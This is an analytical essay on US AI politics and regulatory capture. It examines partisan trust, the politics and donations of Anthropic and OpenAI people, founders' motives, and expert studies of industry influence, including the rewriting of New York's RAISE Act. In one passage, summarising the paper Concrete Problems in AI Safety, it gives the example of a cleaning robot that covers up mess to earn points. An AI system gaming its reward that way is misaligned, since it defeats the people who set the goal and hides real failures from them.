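Trust in the US government to regulate AI seems to depend on who is president. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted it to do so effectively. More than half of Democrats trusted the European Union, compared with a third of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* calls the Democrats' doubts about the US government a reversal.

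Neither party yet has a consistent lead with voters on AI. In mid-September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead on handling the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a Democratic lead. But opinions of the companies are becoming more partisan. The Washington Times (2026) cites a reputation survey in which Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them.

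Politicians also cross party lines. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, introduced the amendment that removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and 17 Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium. In September 2026 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a Senate vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators from both parties were also negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They soon disagreed about how far the bill should go (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

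Party still matters in the states. Democrats control the government in California, New York and Illinois, which passed the main laws on frontier AI. But Democrats have also stopped such bills. Nancy Pelosi opposed California's SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Is Anthropic a left-wing company?

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", according to 404 Media. Most of the evidence about the company's politics concerns people connected with it. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* adds up donations by its chief executive, board members and investors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave a little over $214,000, about 0.1 percent of the total. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, gave $38 million to one group supporting Harris. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings gave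 Democrats more than $20 million before joining Anthropic's board in 2025.

Investors' donations are weak evidence of a company's own politics. Counting them would attribute to OpenAI the money that Marc Andreessen gave to support Trump, because his firm invested in OpenAI.

The Washington Examiner has better evidence about Anthropic's leaders. Amodei compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post he later deleted, and the company hired Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly from the Biden White House. Anthropic's leadership plainly leans Democratic, but OpenAI's did too. Sam Altman gave $200,000 to Biden's 2024 campaign and once compared Trump to Hitler, though he has since praised him. *AI in DC* notes that Altman was once a registered Democrat. The two chief executives have similar political histories but took different positions on SB 53, so party loyalty can't account for the difference.

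Amodei has replied to the charge by emphasising cooperation. In his October 2025 statement, he said that Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan and supported the president's efforts to expand energy supply. Any company would write this while an angry government was buying its products, so his policy proposals are more useful evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for aviation-style regulation of AI and suggests taxing companies or capital gains to support people who permanently lose work to AI. But he also fears that drug regulators will be too slow and sceptical to approve the medicines AI helps discover, and he borrows an argument from Friedrich Hayek, an economist popular with free-market conservatives, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Someone who simply liked regulation would be unlikely to ask for less of it in medicine,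 although faster drug approval would also help Anthropic's pharmaceutical customers.

Anthropic's position hasn't depended on which party is in power either. It supported eventual mandatory testing under Biden and asked Congress for it under Trump. The Pentagon dispute gave the company reasons to distrust the Trump administration, and that distrust may have shaped its draft bill, but Anthropic had wanted safety rules well before the dispute.

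Anthropic's employees fund a political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Federal law limits each employee's contributions to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) lists among the recipients 43 Republicans, who received a total of $104,000, and 38 Democrats, who received $94,250. This near-even split is normal for a corporate committee that wants access to whoever wins, so it is weak evidence of what the donors believe.

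### What employees do with their own money

Transformer's donation tracker, *Anthropic*, lists about $780,000 in personal gifts from the company's staff to seven congressional campaigns, all of them Democratic. But it covers only candidates and groups connected with AI policy, so it can't measure how the workforce votes. Six rich donors, including Amodei, also account for more than three-quarters of the $5.3 million it records from individuals. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 each to a Democratic and a Republican super PAC that support AI safeguards.

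Technology workers lean left even at companies that oppose AI laws. Pardes and Burke, in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, found that only 15 percent of donations from staff at Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans in one midterm cycle, a higher share than before. Meta's staff haven't made the company support safety laws. If left-wing employees were enough to produce Anthropic's policies, most Silicon Valley companies would have similar ones.

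OpenAI's employees provide better evidence of conviction, because some of them paid to oppose their own president. According to Mission Local, Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million to Leading the Future and a pro-Trump super PAC. None of the OpenAI employees in the filings up to June 2026 gave on that scale, and the paper found the top donors among them giving to the other side:

- Sixteen gave $86,000 to the campaign of Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat.
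- Three gave a total of $405,000 to outside groups that supported him.
- Seventeen gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill that OpenAI had opposed.

These employees probably own OpenAI shares, so if Brockman was right about which candidates were good for the industry, their donations went against their own financial interest. Anthropic's employees gave more, but to the side their employer already supported. An Anthropic engineer who donates to Bores could be motivated by fear of AI, loyalty to the company or the value of their shares.

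Donors are still a small and unusual group. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that many of the largest donors at OpenAI seemed to work on safety. Its figures imply that only about 70 Anthropic employees had given by the end of March. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation from the same movement as many of these donors.

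### What the founders wrote before they had revenue

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In an interview the next year, he named AI as the greatest risk of the century, narrowly ahead of an engineered pathogen. His company had nothing to sell at the time, and Google didn't buy it until 2014.

Altman called for AI regulation before OpenAI was founded in December 2015. That February, while running the startup funder Y Combinator, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he asked governments to regulate it, although he thought they regulated technology too much in general. Protecting ChatGPT therefore can't have been his original reason for supporting regulation, though he may have hoped to gain from it when he asked the Senate for licences in 2023.

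OpenAI began as a nonprofit and announced that it would pursue AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a careful rival came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing and help. In 2019, because research had become so expensive, it set up a company that could pay profits to investors. The founding statements are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders wanted people to believe in 2015, and probably of what many of the founders believed themselves, but they are a poor guide to what the company did once it needed billions of dollars.

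*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from June 2016, is more specific. Amodei wrote it at Google with five other researchers, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. They asked how poor design could cause AI systems to have accidents, using a cleaning robot as an example. A robot that gets points for seeing no mess might cover the mess up. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket. They also asked how people could supervise a robot without checking everything it does, and how it would behave in a building unlike those it trained in. They deliberately avoided discussing superintelligence and proposed experiments for each problem.

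"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows that Amodei took AI accidents seriously when AI systems could barely play video games. The paper doesn't propose safety laws, so it doesn't show that he wanted them. Research on preventing accidents was also useful to any company that hoped to sell reliable robots.

Over the next four years Amodei did as much as almost anyone to speed up AI. He helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that preceded ChatGPT. In January 2020 he and several future co-founders of Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. Competitors could use these findings to build better models of their own. In *Empire of AI* (2025) the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to build larger models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would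 have time to make them safe before others caught up.

Critics' most damaging objection is that if danger is a reason to build AI quickly, people who fear AI and people who want to be first will do the same thing, so nobody can tell them apart by their behavior. They may not know their own motives either, given what psychologists have found about motivated belief.

The founding of Anthropic is similarly ambiguous. Seven OpenAI employees left and started the company in 2021 because they thought AI development under Altman had become reckless, according to Mission Local. They gave up jobs at a leading laboratory for a company with no product, almost two years before ChatGPT showed how much money there was to make. That is good evidence of a real disagreement. But founders also own far more of a company than employees do, and have more control over it. The seven could have joined a university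 or a campaign group, as some worried researchers did, but they started a competitor instead.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Suppose one of them owns shares worth $10 billion and a new law raises their value by 10 percent. The founder would keep $200 million of the gain and have $800 million more to donate. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive, but a founder who wants to do good with the money still has good reason to want the company to grow.

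### Effective altruism, techno-optimism and e/acc

Many people in the regulation camp come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that future people matter morally, that their number could be enormous, and that people alive today can make their lives better. On this view, preventing extinction is extremely valuable. Toby Ord, another philosopher in the movement, guessed in *The Precipice* (2020) that AI has a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century.

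Effective altruism has close ties to Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, granted OpenAI $30 million and disclosed that its own director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Dario Amodei and was engaged to his sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. The movement's influence helps explain why Anthropic worried about engineered pandemics and runaway AI when few customers or voters had heard of either. A company looking only for a popular cause in 2021 would more likely have chosen privacy or children's safety.

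Techno-optimists start from the harm that delay causes. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen argues that technology and markets can solve any material problem. He writes that slowing AI causes deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the ideas behind what he describes as a long campaign against progress. His optimism about technology is much older than his AI investments, but he has been a technology entrepreneur or investor for his whole career, so there is no earlier period when he held this view without a financial stake in technology.

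Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, goes further. Its founders set out its principles online in 2022, writing under pseudonyms. They think that physics favours forms of life that capture and use more energy, so civilisation should keep growing and becoming more intelligent. They have no special loyalty to biological humans as the carriers of that intelligence. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the best-known pseudonym, also founded a company that designs AI chips. Few people who lobby against AI laws hold these views, and most talk about China and startups instead.

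Effective altruists and techno-optimists both want to save lives, but a rough calculation shows how they can disagree about delaying AI. Suppose AI could save a million people a year, so that a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would save lives overall only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would lower it by a full percentage point will want the delay, and someone who thinks the danger is science fiction won't. They can therefore disagree completely about AI laws while sharing the same moral goal. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would matter a great deal to MacAskill.

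### What employees expect and fear

Anthropic's staff expect much more from AI than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, the company reported that 91 percent of the employees who answered its survey thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 39 percent of American adults agreed. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. People who expect such rapid progress have a reason to want rules soon, whether or not they own shares. But the survey asked about AI's abilities, and employees who do own shares would also like to believe that their product has a great future.

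Employees' warnings are harder to explain by economic interest. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted training to stop. If training stopped, these employees' shares would probably lose a lot of value. But an employee risks very little by anonymously expressing worry to a reporter.

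Resigning is a bigger sacrifice, though how big depends on where the person goes next. Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that it cared more about "shiny products" than safety, and joined Anthropic, which has since made many of its staff rich. Jacob Coxon left the industry in September 2026, which makes his accusation against both companies harder to dismiss as a career move. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in July over its contract with the Pentagon, according to Mission Local. He had already given money to Wiener's campaign, partly because no US law requires frontier companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. These are a handful of people among thousands of employees, most of whom stayed.

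### People with no stake in AI companies

The same disagreement exists among people who own no part of an AI company. In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama and Joe Biden, also signed. On the other side, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and that drastic measures against superintelligence could do more harm than good. They aren't accelerationists, but they reject many of the restrictions that accelerationists oppose.

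Ordinary people disagree too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent were opposed. It also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so most supporters of the standards can't simply be repeating what Amodei or Altman told them.

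People who own no shares in AI companies can still have an economic interest in AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, expects AI to keep progressing and said that "the speed doesn't really bother me" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

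People with no shares in the industry reach both conclusions, so an executive or investor could have reached either one honestly. The position alone doesn't show whether they are sincere. Money still gives some people more influence, because Andreessen and Anthropic can spend tens of millions of dollars promoting what they believe, while Theusch and Opp each have one vote.

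## Has AI regulation actually been captured?

Nobody has yet proved that AI companies captured a particular AI law. Researchers have documented plenty of lobbying, but lobbying becomes capture only if it makes policy worse for the public. The drafting history of New York's RAISE Act shows how hard that is to prove. It also suggests that the industry has been more successful at weakening rules for everyone than at turning them against newcomers.

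### What policy experts think

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is probably the first systematic study of capture in AI policy. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. None of the interviewees worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI models. The researchers showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

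| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials toward some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers, or supply the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts, or share only the flattering ones | 9 |
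| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for their expertise and fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for sponsored articles or host events with news outlets | 7 |

Only four interviewees named donations and gifts, though a fifth expected them to matter later. AI super PACs have since spent about $79 million on one set of elections, so the ranking would probably be different today.

Most interviewees didn't think the industry had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none at all, than about strict rules that protect big companies. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of them said that barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, and that argument is stronger now. Another said that AI developers hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses and so had no market to protect. That is no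 longer true of Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in one quarter.

The interviews show which kinds of influence experts had noticed, but not what that influence achieved. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and the table may have prompted some of their answers. They also disagreed about what AI regulation is for, giving 14 different goals between them, so they would probably disagree about which policies had failed the public.

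Counting news stories doesn't solve this problem. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), found 249 examples of "capture mechanisms" in 100 articles and urged policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. But a quarter of the articles came from a collection of stories about regulation and capture. The list of mechanisms includes breaking existing copyright or privacy laws and complaining publicly that rules are unfair, both of which a company can do without changing any policy. Two people read each article. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, though they later settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs.

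### Who gives regulators their evidence?

AI companies know more about their models than officials do. One theory, called information capture, is that companies use this advantage to overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this theory by examining responses to US agencies' requests for comment on AI.

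The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. After they removed very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, 2,664 remained. They used AI models to find every source each comment cited, and checked the results against about 100 comments they had marked up by hand. Then they compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

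A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many in comments of the same length, and universities cited research papers at about eight times the rate that businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, however, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and Tran and colleagues suggest that companies leave legal citations to the associations that represent them. The figures for businesses alone therefore understate how much evidence the industry supplies.

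Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work either. More than half of the organisations cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses.

The study is good evidence that companies don't overwhelm regulators with research in public comments. It is weaker evidence about information capture in general, because companies can also gain by withholding evidence, as nine of the 17 interviews in 2024 suggested. They can also make their case in private meetings, which leave no public comments to count.

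Tran and colleagues also don't know whether any of the citations changed a rule, since many of the proposals haven't led to a rule. They describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite comments partly to protect themselves in court.

### What would prove capture?

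Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. To show that companies captured a rule for their own benefit, a critic would need to establish three things:

1. The rule is worse for the public than another rule that officials could realistically have adopted.
2. Officials would have adopted something better if the industry hadn't intervened.
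3. The industry, or some companies in it, gained from the difference.

Critics often show only that companies gained from a rule. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, argues that a match between a rule and one group's wishes doesn't establish capture. Officials may have reached the same view for their own reasons. Successive drafts of a law can help identify capture because they show what changed and when, and sometimes who asked for the change.

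### The rewriting of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in summer 2025. In December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text with wording almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the bargaining). The sponsors won back some provisions, including stricter reporting of safety incidents. Hochul signed the bill that month on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts.

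AI companies clearly benefited, because a developer that already complied with California's law had much less extra work to do in New York.

There is also good evidence that the industry influenced the result. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists argued that state laws should match, and negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, told the San Francisco Public Press that he "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations, and named Andreessen Horowitz. The American Prospect reports that Hochul benefited from fundraisers on both sides of the dispute, and that some sources thought she delayed her decision to get as much as she could from each side.

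But Hochul didn't simply copy the local industry's requests. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reports that her proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had sought. The group preferred some of the original bill's language. Hochul may have wanted New York and California to present a common standard while President Trump was trying to block state AI laws.

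The industry could also have influenced New York's law through California's SB 53, which changed significantly at the request of large AI developers before it passed, according to City & State New York (2025). Hochul adopted some of those changes by copying SB 53, whether or not anyone lobbied her.

It is harder to show that the public lost. A common standard has advantages, and the final law still requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The agreement also created an office to receive the reports. But New York gave up the independent audits that an early version of the bill had required. Illinois enacted audit requirements in July 2026, so legislators could evidently pass them in at least one state. Whether New Yorkers got a worse law depends on whether audits would prevent serious accidents, and people can reasonably disagree about that because auditors may not yet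 know what to test for. The record therefore supports a charge of industry influence but doesn't prove capture.

Officials' conduct may eventually provide better evidence, but nobody knows yet how strictly New York will enforce the law because it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027 (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

### Weaker rules or fewer competitors?

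The changes to the RAISE Act look more like an industry weakening a rule, which Carpenter calls "corrosive" capture, than like leading companies using the rule against newcomers. One amendment even helped newcomers. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, it defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The strictest duties therefore no longer apply to a startup that spends heavily on training but has little revenue, though they still apply to OpenAI and Google. Venture capitalists had good reason to want this change because they invest in startups that might one day train large models.

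The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois exempt small developers from their main duties. If leading companies had captured these laws in Stigler's sense, the drafts should show that a large developer asked for a licence, an expensive fixed requirement or a lower threshold, and that legislators added it. Smaller developers should then have left the market or never entered.

Using one word for both kinds of capture can lead people to the wrong remedy. The public might need a stronger law if companies have watered one down, but a simpler law or none if companies have used one to shut out rivals. For example, someone who cites lobbying against the RAISE Act as proof that regulation protects the leading companies, and then calls for less regulation, is recommending what many of the lobbyists wanted.

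Companies can benefit from accusations of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues cite a study which found that talk of capture helped to legitimise deregulating Boston's ride-for-hire industry. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends "equal skepticism" toward corporations that ask for regulation and corporations that oppose it.

### Does a sponsor's motive matter?

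A company can support a good law for selfish reasons. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. If a developer supports mandatory audits for that reason, and an audit then stops the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer's motive doesn't make the people the audit protected any less safe.

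The best reply is that companies' economic interests shape details that outsiders can't judge. The same staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared arguing with them to arguing about strategy with the military, which knows far more of the statistics and can produce more. A few words can make a great difference, such as those that determined when the 72-hour reporting deadline in Anthropic's draft bill started to run.

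Companies may also use safety research to influence the law. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that developers present techniques such as encryption, evaluations and alignment methods as answers to public concerns, but that these techniques also work as "mechanisms of legal influence". Tran and colleagues describe, for example, how technical claims about safety can steer officials toward voluntary standards that suit the companies. The techniques may still make AI safer.

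A company's motive for drafting a law matters most to people who can't evaluate the law themselves. An expert who can compare two drafts line by line learns little more from knowing why a company wrote one of them, but a legislator without that expertise has good reason to ask what the company stood to gain from each definition, deadline and threshold.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. The technology is complicated, the stakes are high and a few companies dominate the field, so officials may depend on those companies for advice and write rules that entrench them and harm smaller developers. Metcalf also finds weaknesses in existing proposals for preventing capture.

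The article warns about what could happen and doesn't show that companies have captured any existing law. The conditions it describes would also make it easier for companies to talk officials out of regulating at all. Relying on general law instead of AI-specific statutes, as Dickinson recommends, would keep companies from writing special rules for themselves, but it would also give many of them what they are lobbying for.

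### Which safeguards might work?

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured which safeguards protect them from capture. The available evidence is mainly expert opinion and a few individual cases.

**Independent funding** could help, because auditors and academics who depend on AI companies for money or computing power may hesitate to criticise them. Wei and colleagues recommend separate funding for both groups, and more technical staff in government. But public funding alone doesn't prevent industry influence. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that companies such as Scale AI set or helped to set many of the testing standards at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. A publicly funded evaluator therefore also needs enough in-house expertise to reject a company's proposed test.

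**Publishing drafts early** would let outsiders find harmful details while legislators can still change them. A European policy executive told Wei and colleagues that the period before a formal proposal may matter most, because it largely determines what the law will look like. New Yorkers learned about Hochul's rewrite from anonymous sources. Anthropic's draft bill is the best evidence that publicity can work. Within days of Politico publishing the text, the company promised to narrow the bill's preemption clause. But this is only one case, and the company's allies were unusually angry.

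Disclosing meetings with lobbyists seems less promising. One interviewee expected it to help only slightly, and most doubted that transparency would be enough. Even in formal consultations, agencies hadn't published some of the comments, and Tran and colleagues had to file freedom of information requests for 146 of them.

**Limits on changing jobs** address a different problem, that officials may go easy on a company they hope to join. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, took a stake in the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. In their 100 articles, Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry. In four of those cases, the official still owned part of a company while in office.

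The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about how much this mattered in 2024. One said that government ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to recognise conflicts of interest, which better training could fix. Strict limits on job changes can make it harder for governments to hire the experts they need, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. Higher pay for regulators might keep more of them in government.

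Other proposals would spread oversight among several bodies so that there is no single regulator for companies to capture. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make private oversight voluntary and reward companies that opt in with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

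Competition might encourage private regulators to develop better tests, but companies could also choose the least demanding one. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and under both plans the government would oversee the private regulators. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby the officials who decide which regulators may operate.
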